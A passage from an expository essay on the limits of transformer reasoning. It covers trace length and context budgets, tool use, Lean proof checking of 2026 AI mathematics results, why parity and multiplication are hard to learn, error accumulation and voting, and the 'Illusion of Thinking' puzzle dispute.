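These figures are rough because they ignore constant factors. At ten tokens per step, the limit for an $n^2$ method would be 316 instead of 1,000. The table shows that a better method can raise the limit more than extra tokens do. For multiplication, switching from the schoolbook method to the Fourier method raises the limit about 63-fold, while using a hundred times as many tokens with the schoolbook method raises it only tenfold. Amiri and colleagues trained small transformers to write out a trace of the Fourier type, and the models succeeded at every length tested, up to 16 binary digits. Similar calculations set the token limits in experiments with the Tower of Hanoi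 puzzle.

Computation grows faster than the number of tokens, because each new token attends to all the earlier ones. A trace of a million tokens involves about $5 \times 10^{11}$ pairs of tokens for each attention head. Tomlinson and colleagues point out that if the length of a trace grows linearly with the input, the computation grows at least quadratically.

If the million-token limit applies to what the model can read at once, and not to how much it can write in total, the model can solve larger problems by discarding text it no longer needs. Feng and colleagues' dynamic programming tasks include edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one string into another. For two strings of length $n$, the method fills in a table of about $n^2$ entries, computing each from neighbours in the same row or the one before. Once a row is complete, the model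 can discard the rows above it. For strings of length 10,000, it could write the 100 million entries in about a hundred segments, starting each with the two strings and the last row, which take about 30,000 tokens. The model still writes the same total number of tokens, but attention compares about a hundred times fewer pairs.

*PENCIL* (2025) proves a general version of this. A transformer can simulate a computation that takes $T$ steps and $S$ cells of memory by writing on the order of $T$ tokens while keeping at most on the order of $S$ in context. Shortening the text by a constant factor helps much less. *MEMENTO* (2026) aims to summarise each block of reasoning in about 10% of its tokens. If a model kept all those summaries, an $n^2$ method would reach about $n = 3{,}200$ instead of 1,000.

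Some problems require keeping many intermediate results. In circuit evaluation, for example, a gate near the end may need a value from near the beginning. *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* (2026) considers networks that run in a loop, where the state carried between rounds grows only like a power of $\log n$. Even with quasi-polynomially many rounds, such a network cannot solve P-complete problems like circuit evaluation, unless every problem in P can be solved with that amount of memory. A network that writes out a full trace of polynomial length can solve them. The result does not apply to loops that keep a separate state for every position in the text.

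When a model summarises its own reasoning, it also has to judge which details it will need later. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) trains a separate summariser to make this judgement, based on how well an unchanged reasoning model continues from each summary.

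## Tools, external memory and solvers

In a reasoning trace, each step of a computation takes the model at least one token. A model that can run code can instead write a short program and have an ordinary processor do the steps one after another, at billions per second. The bounds on serial depth and trace length still hold for the network, but they now apply only to its own work of choosing a method, stating the problem in a form the tool accepts, and reading the result. If a million shuffles of the cups are in a file, a program of a few lines can follow the ball through all of them in about a second, and its length doesn't depend on the number of shuffles.

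### A route through 20 cities

Suppose a user gives a model the 190 distances between 20 cities and asks for the shortest round trip. To be certain of the answer without a tool, the model could write out the Held-Karp method, which builds long routes from the shortest partial ones. With the starting city fixed, the table has about 5 million entries, and filling it takes about 45 million additions. The formula $n^2 \cdot 2^n$ gives a figure nine times higher because it ignores constant factors. At ten tokens per addition, the trace would be 450 million tokens long. Even at one error per million additions, the model would make about 45 errors. Many of these would do no harm, but one that made a partial route look too short could make the final answer wrong.

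In practice, a model without tools would write down a plausible tour, try some changes and stop. It might well find the shortest tour of 20 cities this way, but it would have no proof that the tour was the shortest.

A program of about 20 lines does the same 45 million additions in less than a minute on a laptop.

| | Written out in tokens | Written as a program |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens the model writes | about 450 million | a few hundred |
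| Where the table is stored | in the trace | in the computer's memory |
| Likely errors | arithmetic slips, losing its place | a bad method, a bug, a misread question |

The model still has to pick a good method. A program that tried every tour would run for almost two years at a billion tours a second. The model also has to state the problem correctly. If the program leaves out the journey home, it will find the shortest one-way route, which may visit the cities in a different order, with no error message. The model can test its program on eight cities by comparing its answer with the result of a search through all 2,520 tours. That would catch most bugs, but not a misunderstanding of the question that both programs share.

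### Token budgets with a tool

Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, prove two theorems about models with tools. In the first, the right answer includes the output of a "random oracle", a black box that assigns each input a fixed random string of $m$ bits. A model that cannot query the box has to guess the string, and succeeds with probability $2^{-m}$. The theorem is correct, but no amount of reasoning could recover the string, so the box resembles a search engine more than a code interpreter. Lin and Xu present it as an idealisation of hash functions such as SHA-256, but the SHA-256 algorithm is public, and a model could in principle work through it in text.

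The second theorem is closer to the example of the 20 cities. A program for a repetitive task has roughly the same length however large the task is, whereas a written-out computation grows with it. So for any token budget, there is a problem size beyond which only the model with the tool can carry out the method. (As printed, the theorem names one problem size for all budgets, which cannot be right, because a large enough budget covers any single size. The proof supports the weaker version.)

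Lin and Xu overstate the saving in one of their examples, a system of 1,000 linear equations that a program solves using "a few tokens". Such a system has a million coefficients. Lin and Xu count the tokens in the prompt and in whatever goes into the tool, so if the coefficients are in the prompt, a model needs at least a million tokens with or without the tool. The tool then saves only the several hundred million arithmetic steps. The token count stays constant only if the data are already in a file or a formula can generate them. Where the input is stored also matters for the lower bounds on reasoning tokens that Tomlinson and colleagues proved. A program can easily check whether a string has more 1s than 0s, but if the model has to copy the string into the program first, it writes as many tokens as the bound requires.

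Lin and Xu also trained two versions of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 10,000 mathematics problems, one with a Python interpreter and one without. They then gave each version 256 attempts per problem on 512 of the hardest problems in the Omni-MATH benchmark. On 15.4% of the problems, only the version with the interpreter ever found the answer, and on 1.8% only the other version did. The gap was widest on problems that a textbook algorithm solves, but the interpreter also gave an advantage of about 9% on the problems that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rated as the most abstract. In one case, the model guessed from a simple example that a constant was $\sqrt{3}$, checked the guess numerically in other cases, and then looked for a proof. One success in 256 attempts shows that a model can find an answer, but not that it is reliable.

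Using a tool more often does not necessarily help. When Lin and Xu changed the training to encourage early use of code, the average number of runs per problem rose from 1.3 to 3.3, but accuracy on a 2025 competition stayed the same. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) compares two larger models on that competition and two other problem sets. GPT-OSS-120B used code on 99.7% of the problems and MiniMax-M2.7 on 66.4%, but their scores never differed by more than about one percentage point. Faulty tool calls can also mislead a model, and *PruneTIR* (2026) describes a way to prune them while the model is working.

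### Files and shared stores

A model that can read at most $C$ tokens at a time, from a vocabulary of $V$, has about $V^C$ possible contexts, so on its own it is a machine with a fixed, though enormous, number of states. Once it can read and write files, it has the two parts of a Turing machine, a fixed control unit and a store that can grow without limit. In the set-up of *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, variables persist from one piece of code to the next, so a model can refer to a table of millions of entries by name. The model still has to keep track of the table and retrieve the right part of it.

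Several models can also work on one task through a shared store. If $k$ agents take $t$ steps each, one agent with the same files could simulate them in turn in about $kt$ steps. So one agent with enough tokens can solve anything that several agents can. Using several can save a lot of time if the task divides into parts, but almost none if every step needs the result of the last.

Formal proof is easy to divide among agents. In a proof assistant such as Lean, people or models write proofs as code, and a program checks that every step follows from basic rules. An agent needs only a lemma's statement to use it, so other agents can work on its proof at the same time. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that a swarm of agents had translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 11 days. The translation had about 13 million lines, far more than one model could read at once. By November,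 Anthropic could do it in 30 hours, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*.

### Proof checkers

Small errors accumulate over a long proof. At 99% accuracy per step, a model gets a 1,000-step proof entirely right about once in 23,000 attempts. If a checker tests each step and the model retries any step that fails, the model needs about 1,010 single-step attempts to finish the proof, so its errors add only about 1% to the work. The model still needs a plan that works, because the checker tests steps but does not suggest them.

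A checker also makes a low success rate more useful, because it can separate the successes from the failures. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released full or partial solutions to 372 open problems in mathematics, many with proofs in Lean. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation per result. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates that each result took very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly 9% of them.

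One of the results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot posed in 2002. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which each clue links two variables, so that the value of one determines the value of the other. It is easy to tell whether all the clues can hold at once, since one can try each value for a variable and follow the links. Khot conjectured that it is NP-hard to tell puzzles in which nearly all the clues can hold from puzzles in which hardly any can.

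The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for years. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), her husband, Aaronson, reports that she told him the paper is so badly written that nobody could follow it without an AI's help, and that the proof invents a strange new code, unlike the ones theorists had used. Aaronson wrote the day after the release that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet, but he was "pretty sure" that this one was correct because it came with a Lean certificate.

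The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture was proved a month later. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had conjectured that if a polynomial of degree $d$ takes $n$ bits as input, always has a value between 0 and 1, and varies enough, then at least one bit must have a substantial influence on its value, however large $n$ is. For example, in $0.1 + 0.5x_4 + 0.2x_1x_2 + 0.1x_3$, flipping $x_4$ always changes the value by 0.5, while flipping any other bit changes it by at most 0.2. A quantum computer's probability of answering "yes" is a polynomial of this kind. An ordinary computer can therefore imitate the quantum computer by repeatedly reading the most influential bit, and on most inputs it needs only polynomially more reads than the quantum computer.

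The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) found the proof with a research system that ran a non-public Anthropic model. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that the system had a complete proof on the third day, Lean accepted it, and the system then improved the result twice. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), Aaronson says he hasn't yet understood the proof, but believes it because Lean certified it and other experts have gone through it. Four of those experts, at MIT and Stanford, have written an exposition.

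Human reading speed no longer limits which machine-checked proofs people can accept as correct. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis has 17.4 million lines (Aaronson, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Reading it at one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would take more than 16 years.

DeMillo and Lipton (2026) object in *The Industrialization of Noise* that mathematicians accept a theorem only after reading, criticising and absorbing its proof, and that hundreds of unreadable manuscripts will overwhelm their limited attention. They made the same case against formal verification of programs in 1979, with Alan Perlis. This is a serious worry about mathematics as a human activity, but it has less bearing on what AI systems can do, since a system that produces a correct proof has solved the problem whether or not anyone has understood the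 proof.

### Correct answers to the wrong question

A checker establishes that a proof proves the statement in the code, which may not be the statement people had in mind. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). One might write Fermat's Last Theorem as

$$\forall a, b, c, n \in \mathbb{N}: \; n \ge 3 \Rightarrow a^n + b^n \neq c^n$$

In Lean the natural numbers include 0, so $a = b = c = 0$ is a counterexample and the statement is false. Lean would never accept a proof of it. A statement that covers too few cases is more dangerous. If it covered only odd values of $a$, $b$ and $c$, it would be trivially true, because the sum of two odd numbers is even. Lean would accept a proof of a line or two, and a careless reader might think that the machine had proved Fermat's theorem.

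Buzzard counted 290 results in OpenAI's release that came with Lean code. In about 38 of them, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. Often the code covers an intermediate result instead. By the time he wrote, OpenAI had retracted three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had a Lean proof. Lean has had a bug that made it unsound, but the first thing Buzzard asks about any such proof is whether its formal statement matches the paper's theorem.

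How hard that is to answer depends on the theorem. OpenAI also proved that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in part of the region where some might have been. Leech and colleagues note that the Lean statement of this result takes nine lines and uses a standard definition from Lean's main library. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups, which the startup Axiom Math formalised, relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions. In November, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most complicated of them.

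The written argument can also differ from the formal one. Cole (2026), in *Millennium Prize Problems Status Update*, reports that a group at ETH Zurich found inconsistencies between papers and code in work from OpenAI, Axiom Math and others. Leonardo de Moura, who co-founded the organisation that develops Lean, considers errors in stating a problem serious but is less worried by differences in the argument, as long as the solution stands. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found that the written and formal arguments differ in OpenAI's proof about the Navier-Stokes equations for fluid flow.

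They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose, which a faithful translation requires, is harder in general than the halting problem. This result, too, is about every possible text, so it does not prevent a mathematician from reading nine lines of code and deciding whether they mean what they should.

### Problems that stay hard

Lower bounds that hold for all programs also hold for programs a model writes. The Held-Karp method for the travelling salesman problem, with the starting city fixed, would still take about 15,600 years for 60 cities at a billion additions a second. If the conjectures behind encryption are true, they limit these programs too.

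OpenAI's model has also proved that some problems are hard. One of these proofs concerns Max-Cut, which asks for a way to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Michel Goemans and David Williamson published a fast method in 1995 that guarantees about 87.8% of the maximum. The proof, included in the October release, shows that guaranteeing any more than that is NP-hard. If P differs from NP, this worst-case limit applies to the model that found the proof as much as to any other machine.

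People also misread the new impossibility theorems. After PSI's announcement, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos told his followers that "the dream of quantum supremacy is dead". Aaronson replied that the theorem rules out one kind of quantum speed-up, for yes-or-no questions about random inputs. He and others had already conjectured that this kind did not exist. The theorem doesn't affect Peter Shor's quantum algorithm for factoring, which depends on a hidden repeating pattern.

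Models can also look for better algorithms, but a theoretical improvement may be useless in practice. OpenAI's release includes the first method for multiplying two $n$-digit numbers in asymptotically fewer than $n \log n$ steps. Aaronson gives its running time as $O(n \log^{0.9999999999999} n)$, "give or take some 9's". For numbers with a trillion digits, that saves less than one step in a trillion, even if the constant factors are the same.

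## What a transformer can represent, what it learns and what it does reliably

A model that uses a tool still has to write the right program for the tool to run. A theorem about expressivity can only partly answer whether it will, because that also depends on training. People sometimes mistake a proof that suitable weights exist for a sign that trained models can do a task, or wrongly conclude from trained models' failures that no transformer could succeed. The same network might do the task after different training.

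### Why parity is hard to learn

Theorists have designed transformers that compute parity at every length, but Chiang and Cholak could not get one to learn it from examples. Hahn and Rofin (2024) offer an explanation in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*

Training starts from random weights and changes them in many small steps, each of which slightly reduces the network's error on some examples. This works best if weights that are nearly right give answers that are nearly right. Hahn and Rofin proved that weights that compute parity lack this property when strings are long.

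The theorem uses average sensitivity, like the proof about one-layer transformers. For strings of $n$ bits, this is $n$ for parity (flipping any bit changes the answer), about $\sqrt{n}$ for deciding whether most of the bits are 1, and 1 for reading off the first bit. Suppose that a network answers 1 or −1, and that someone moves its weights a distance $\rho$ in a random direction. Let $S_\rho(n)$ be the average squared change in its output over all strings of length $n$. Then, if the network is wide enough for its depth, as most language models are,

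$$\lim_{\rho \to 0} \; \liminf_{n \to \infty} \; S_\rho(n) \;\ge\; \liminf_{n \to \infty} \frac{\text{average sensitivity}}{n} \;-\; \delta$$

where $\delta$ shrinks exponentially as the network gets wider. For parity, the right-hand side is close to 1. A change of that size is what one would see if the altered network answered 0, halfway between its two possible answers, on every string. For the majority question the right-hand side is no more than 0, so the theorem predicts no difficulty, and transformers do learn that task well.

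In this formula, $n$ goes to infinity before $\rho$ goes to 0. Even a tiny change in the weights can ruin the answers on long enough strings, but at any given length a small enough change may do no harm. So the theorem does not rule out learning parity on short strings, and Hahn and Rofin's small networks learned it on strings of up to 30 bits. They measured sharpness, meaning how much the output changes when the weights move slightly. It rose steadily with length for parity and hardly at all for three less sensitive functions. At 25 bits, the error dropped suddenly during training, and sharpness jumped at the same moment. Hahn and Rofin left out the runs that failed to learn the function, so these results don't show how often training succeeds.

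The theorem also describes the neighbourhood of a solution, not the path training takes to reach it. It covers encoders, which process the whole string at once, whereas language models process text from left to right. It is still the best available explanation of why a function that transformers can represent is so hard for them to learn.

A reasoning trace that records the running parity removes the difficulty, because each token depends on only two bits and no single step is sensitive to the whole string. With such a trace, sharpness stayed low even for strings of about 300 bits, so traces help with learning as well as serial depth.

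Hahn and Rofin also trained networks on some of the 1,024 possible ten-bit strings, labelled by a random rule, and tested how the networks labelled the rest. The rules the networks learned were less sensitive than the true ones. This tendency leads to wrong guesses when the right answer depends on every detail of the input, but it probably helps in the many practical tasks where only a few details matter.

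### Multiplication

To multiply 12 by 34 on paper, one adds products of digits in columns. The units column holds 2 × 4 = 8. The tens column holds 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, so one writes 0 and carries 1. The hundreds column holds 1 × 3 plus the carry, which makes 4, so the answer is 408. With longer numbers, the middle digits are the hardest to get right. In a product of two four-digit numbers, the fourth digit from the right depends on ten of the sixteen digit products.

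*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of training small networks on 80,800 products of four-digit numbers.

| Training | Network | Products exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers only | 2 layers, 4 heads | about 1% |
| Questions and answers only | 12 layers, 8 heads | about 1% |
| Written steps, gradually removed | 2 layers, 4 heads | 100% |
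| Questions and answers, plus predicting each column's running total | 2 layers, 4 heads | 99% |

The networks in the first and third rows have the same shape, so the first could also represent a solution, but ordinary training did not find one. Making the network larger didn't help. The failing network got about 81% of the digits right. It learned the two lowest digits and the highest one quickly, later learned the third lowest, and never learned the four in between.

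Bai and colleagues also found that, in the network that succeeded, each head in the first layer attends to one digit from each number, and the layer stores information about the product of those digits at that position. The second layer collects the stored products needed for a given column. The extra training target in the last row of the table pushed a network towards a similar arrangement.

In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) introduced the method of gradually removing written steps. They first trained GPT-2 Small, which has 117 million parameters, to write out the whole multiplication before the answer. They then repeatedly deleted a few tokens from the start of the working and trained the model further, until it gave the answer directly. For nine-digit numbers, the working had been 246 tokens long.

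| Products exactly right | 4 × 4 digits | 5 × 5 | 7 × 7 | 9 × 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, answers only | 29% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Small, steps gradually removed | 100% | 95% | 95% | 99% |
| GPT-4, no written steps | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4, written steps | 77% | 44% | 3% | 0% |

GPT-4's score of zero on nine-digit products was weak evidence about what transformers can do, since the far smaller GPT-2 Small could do them without writing any steps. The table doesn't show that GPT-2 Small was the better model in general, because GPT-4 had only five worked examples in its prompt and no special training.

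The method did not get GPT-2 Small to do all the working internally for eleven-digit numbers, although a version that still wrote out part of it got over 70% right at four times the speed. On grade-school word problems, the larger model Mistral 7B scored 51% after this training, compared with 38% when trained on answers alone and 68% when it wrote out its steps. These experiments don't show whether the remaining gap is due to what the network can represent or what it learned in training. Later work has tried other ways of guiding the hidden steps. For example, *SIM-CoT* (2025) supervises each step separately.

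The title of Bai and colleagues' paper is too broad, since they cite a specially trained model with two billion parameters that reached 95% accuracy on four-digit products without written steps. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that researchers created much of the difficulty by writing numbers as a line of digits. If the products of digits lie on a two-dimensional grid, each step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells, and a network that works locally on the grid needs only 321 parameters. That network is not a transformer, so the result doesn't settle what a transformer can learn through ordinary training, but it does show that multiplication is not inherently hard for a neural network to compute.

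### Three tasks that defeated GPT-4

Two years earlier, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, had reported some of the best-known failures of this kind. They tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on three tasks that combine many simple steps:

- long multiplication of numbers with up to five digits;
- logic grid puzzles, in which one uses clues to work out who lives in which house and what they own;
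- choosing numbers from a list so that their sum is as large as possible, without choosing two neighbours. From 3, 5, 4 the best choice is 3 and 4.

All three models did well on the smallest problems, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero as the problems grew. When multiplying two three-digit numbers, ChatGPT was right 55% of the time and GPT-4 was right 59% of the time.

Dziri and colleagues then trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplications, 142,000 lists and 41,000 puzzles. It became almost perfect on problems of the sizes it had trained on and failed on larger ones, even when the training examples included the working. Training longer on multiplication made no difference in two runs that cost $50,000 and $40,000. When the model wrote out its working for products of a four-digit and a two-digit number, 82.3% of its correct final answers came after working that contained at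 least one mistake. Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models were matching parts of a problem to parts they had seen in training and had not learned the general procedure.

This is good evidence about those models and that way of training them. Some of the paper's wording goes further, suggesting that transformers could be "inherently limited" on such tasks. But the paper also notes that all three tasks belong to a class that transformers can express, and that a limited budget kept the researchers from testing more training. Their evidence therefore concerned what transformers learn and do reliably, and could not establish a limit on what they can represent.

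In January 2025, the Quanta Magazine article *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations* combined these experiments with the theorem by Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou about composing functions. Its summary described "a hard limit" to the models' abilities. Neither the experiments nor the theorem supports that claim, because the experiments showed what particular models had learned by 2023 and the theorem covers a single layer.

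By then, newer models had done much better on the same tasks. In September 2024, Yuntian Deng, who developed the step-removal method, reported that OpenAI's o1 could multiply numbers of up to nine digits with decent accuracy, while GPT-4o struggled beyond four. In February 2025, he found that its successor o3-mini performed well up to about 13 digits. On ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 logic grid puzzles, o1 solved about 80%, while the best models that did not write long reasoning traces solved about a third. These models still got worse as the problems grew, as Dziri and colleagues had found, but the size at which the decline began depended on the model.

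A model that can run code can easily multiply numbers and solve the list problem at any of these sizes, using a calculator for multiplication and a few lines of code for the list problem.

### Errors that add up

As in the cup puzzle, small errors add up over a long task. If a model does each step correctly with probability $p$, its errors are independent and it never repairs them, then it completes $n$ steps without a mistake with probability $p^n$. At 99.9% accuracy per step, that probability is 90% for 100 steps, 37% for 1,000 and about 0.005% for 10,000.

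In a 2023 talk, LeCun argued that language models that generate one token at a time are doomed. His argument was that each token has some probability $e$ of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, so an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability $(1-e)^n$, which falls exponentially as $n$ grows. He thought that only a major redesign could fix this.

The formula is right if a single bad token makes the answer wrong for good. But a reasoning trace can contain a mistake, a remark that something doesn't add up, and a corrected calculation, and only the final answer has to be right. Dziri and colleagues' own theorem about repeated steps allows for this. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability of going wrong at each step, and $c$ the probability of getting back on track at each step after an error. The probability $s_n$ of being on track after $n$ steps is then

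$$s_n = (1 - \varepsilon)\, s_{n-1} + c\,(1 - s_{n-1})$$

As $n$ grows, this settles at $c/(c+\varepsilon)$ and does not fall to zero unless $c$ is zero. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, a small chance of repair makes a big difference:

| Chance of repairing an error, per step | On track after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| 0 | 37% |
| 0.1% | 57% |
| 1% | 91% |
| 10% | 99% |

Dziri and colleagues assume that $c$ is much smaller than $\varepsilon$, because a model that receives a wrong intermediate result would reach the right next one only by luck. This is reasonable for a model that just continues from its last result, but not for one that rereads its work, tries a second method or runs a test. So the argument from compounding error depends on how often a system detects its mistakes, which is an empirical question.

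A language model that checks for mistakes can also make them. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) describes a case in which GPT-4 wrote plans for 100 Blocksworld problems, and 40 of its first plans were valid. A second copy of GPT-4 evaluated the plans. If the evaluator rejected 10% of valid plans and accepted 10% of invalid ones, it would accept 36 of the 40 valid plans and 6 of the 60 invalid ones. Checking would then cut the share of invalid plans from 60% to 14%. A sound proof checker such as Lean would cut it to zero, but most tasks have no such checker.

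### A million moves

Voting can catch errors without a checker. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied it to the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle on which Apple researchers had seen the accuracy of reasoning models collapse. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes $2^{20} - 1 = 1{,}048{,}575$ moves. A model that got each move right 99.9% of the time would have about a $10^{-456}$ chance of getting them all right.

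The researchers gave every move to a fresh call of GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that writes no long reasoning trace. Each call received the strategy, the disk positions and the previous move, and had to return the next move and the new disk positions. Several calls voted on each move, and the first answer to lead every other by $k$ votes won.

One can work out how reliable this rule is. Suppose that each vote is independent, right with probability $p$, and otherwise always for the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer $k$ ahead. It has $k$ more right votes than wrong ones. Reversing every vote gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer $k$ ahead, and that sequence is less likely by a factor of $(p/(1-p))^k$. The factor is the same for every such pair of sequences, so it also gives the odds that the right answer wins:

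$$P(\text{wrong move}) = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\dfrac{p}{1-p}\right)^{k}}$$

With $p = 0.99$ and $k = 4$, the odds that a move is right are $99^4$ to 1, or about 96 million to 1, so about one move in $10^8$ goes wrong. The probability that all 1,048,575 moves are right is about 98.9%. With a lead of three votes it would be only 34%, and with a lead of five it would be 99.99%. Each extra vote of lead multiplies the number of moves the system can handle by about 99, so the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the task's length. With a lead of four, the average move takes about 4.1 votes.

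This works only if the voting happens at each step. If each call made 1,000 moves with 99% accuracy per move, almost no call would get them all right, and the researchers would have to collect a huge number of answers to find two matching correct ones.

GPT-4.1 mini chose the correct move more than 99% of the time, and a lead of three votes was enough for the system to make every move correctly. Meyerson and colleagues describe this as the first error-free solution of a task with a million language-model steps.

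The calculation depends on the votes for the same move being independent. Errors on different moves need not be independent, because the chance that any move fails is at most the sum of the individual chances. If the model preferred a particular wrong move in even one position, extra votes would make failure there more likely. In a trial on 10,000 positions, two runs never erred on the same one. In the full run, however, the first two votes were both wrong in far more positions than independence predicts when the researchers accepted very long replies and repaired badly formatted ones. They had noticed that errors were much more common in replies over about 700 tokens, so the system discarded any reply that exceeded 750 tokens or broke the required format. This removed many of the shared errors, though one move still took 18 rounds of voting.

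The experiment shows that errors need not accumulate over a long task, but its conditions were favourable. The prompt contained the strategy, and people had already divided the task into moves that each needed little information. The moves were easy, and so was detecting when two answers matched exactly. A program of a few lines can solve the puzzle. In a task such as running a company's accounts or writing a large program, someone has to find the right steps first, and two correct answers may look different.

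### Easy questions, every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) measured reliability on questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form 136 families of four closely related variants. The strictest score counts a family only if the model answers all four variants correctly on every repeated attempt. With four attempts at each variant, the model must get all 16 answers right.

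| Average or range for the best five of 18 models | Score |
|---|---|
| Questions right on a single attempt | 96% to 98% |
| Families solved when one success in four attempts is enough | 100% |
| Families solved when every attempt must succeed | 85.8% (80.5% to 92.4%) |

The second row shows that these models could do the tasks, so the missing 14% in the last row is a failure of reliability. Weaker models had much larger gaps, up to 80 percentage points.

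If errors were independent and equally likely on every question, a model with 97% accuracy would get 16 out of 16 only 61% of the time. The best models did better because their errors cluster on certain questions. Clustering raises this score but makes voting less effective, because when a model misreads the same picture on most attempts, the wrong answer wins the vote.

In May and June 2026, the researchers chose starting questions that at least one model in a test group of then-current models had got wrong, so the 3% error rate doesn't show how often models get easy questions wrong in general. A company that wants to know how reliable a model is on its own tasks has to measure it on those tasks.

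Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, although only 316 of the 544 questions include pictures. According to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, 31% of the wrong answers came from misjudging a position, direction or path, and 23% from miscounting objects. Longer reasoning helped much less with these mistakes than with mistakes on text, probably because it cannot recover a detail that the model misread in the picture. No impossibility theorem predicts such failures, since the inputs are short and the tasks need few steps.

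## The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

"The Illusion of Thinking," published by Apple researchers in June 2025, reported that the accuracy of reasoning models fell to zero as puzzles grew larger. Many readers took this for a fundamental limit, although the paper contains no theorem and a simple program can solve its puzzles at the sizes where the models failed.

### Four puzzles

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used puzzles because models may have seen the questions in standard mathematics benchmarks during training. They could also make a puzzle larger without changing its rules. Besides the Tower of Hanoi, they chose three others:

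- In Checkers Jumping, $N$ red and $N$ blue checkers stand in a line with one empty space between them. The two colours have to swap sides by sliding forward or jumping over one checker of the other colour.
- In River Crossing, $N$ actors and their $N$ agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the player rearranges $N$ blocks as in the planning tests, but has only three stacks.

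"The Illusion of Thinking" tested the reasoning models Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. It compared the first two with counterparts that don't write a long reasoning trace, and allowed both pairs up to 64,000 tokens. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size. A program played through the moves, and a single illegal move made the attempt a failure.

| Puzzle | Moves in the shortest solution | Size at which accuracy collapsed |
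|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | $2^N - 1$ | 8 or 9 disks (255 or 511 moves) |
| Checkers Jumping | $(N+1)^2 - 1$ | 4 checkers of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | roughly proportional to $N$ | 3 pairs (11 moves) |
| Blocks World | roughly proportional to $N$ | about 30 blocks |

On the smallest puzzles, the models without traces did as well as the reasoning models or better. Traces helped at medium sizes, and at large sizes both kinds of model failed every time. The reasoning models also wrote less on the puzzles that were too large for them, although they had tokens left.

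When the researchers gave the models the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size as before. This finding surprised them most, because they had expected following a procedure to be much easier than finding one. They concluded that current approaches may be running into "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

### Size, length and hardness

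The Tower of Hanoi has very long solutions but is not a hard problem in the sense of complexity theory. To move $n$ disks, one moves the top $n-1$ to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then moves the $n-1$ disks onto it. Each added disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so $n$ disks take $2^n - 1$ moves. Ten disks take 1,023 moves and fifteen take 32,767.

Each of these moves is easy to find. On every odd-numbered move, the smallest disk goes one peg along, always in the same direction around the three pegs. On every even-numbered move, the solver makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. One can also find the disk for any move without working through the earlier ones, by counting how many times the move's number can be halved before it becomes odd. For move 100 the count is two, so the third-smallest disk moves. A program's running time grows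 exponentially with the number of disks only because the number of moves does. The travelling salesman problem, by contrast, has a short answer that is hard to find.

Different puzzles of the same size can have solutions of different lengths. The solution to Checkers Jumping with 15 checkers of each colour is only as long as the solution to Tower of Hanoi with eight disks.

River Crossing has short solutions, but finding them takes search. With three pairs, each of the six people and the boat can be on either bank, so there are at most 128 arrangements. A program can check them all instantly. Larger puzzles can be easier to solve. If the boat holds four, two pairs can row over and one pair can row back, repeating this until everyone is across. Actors never leave their own agents, so nobody breaks the rule, and 100 pairs need 197 crossings. Shojaee and colleagues note that comparisons of computational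 complexity are asymptotic and do not hold at the small sizes where the models they tested collapsed.

### Marcus's reading

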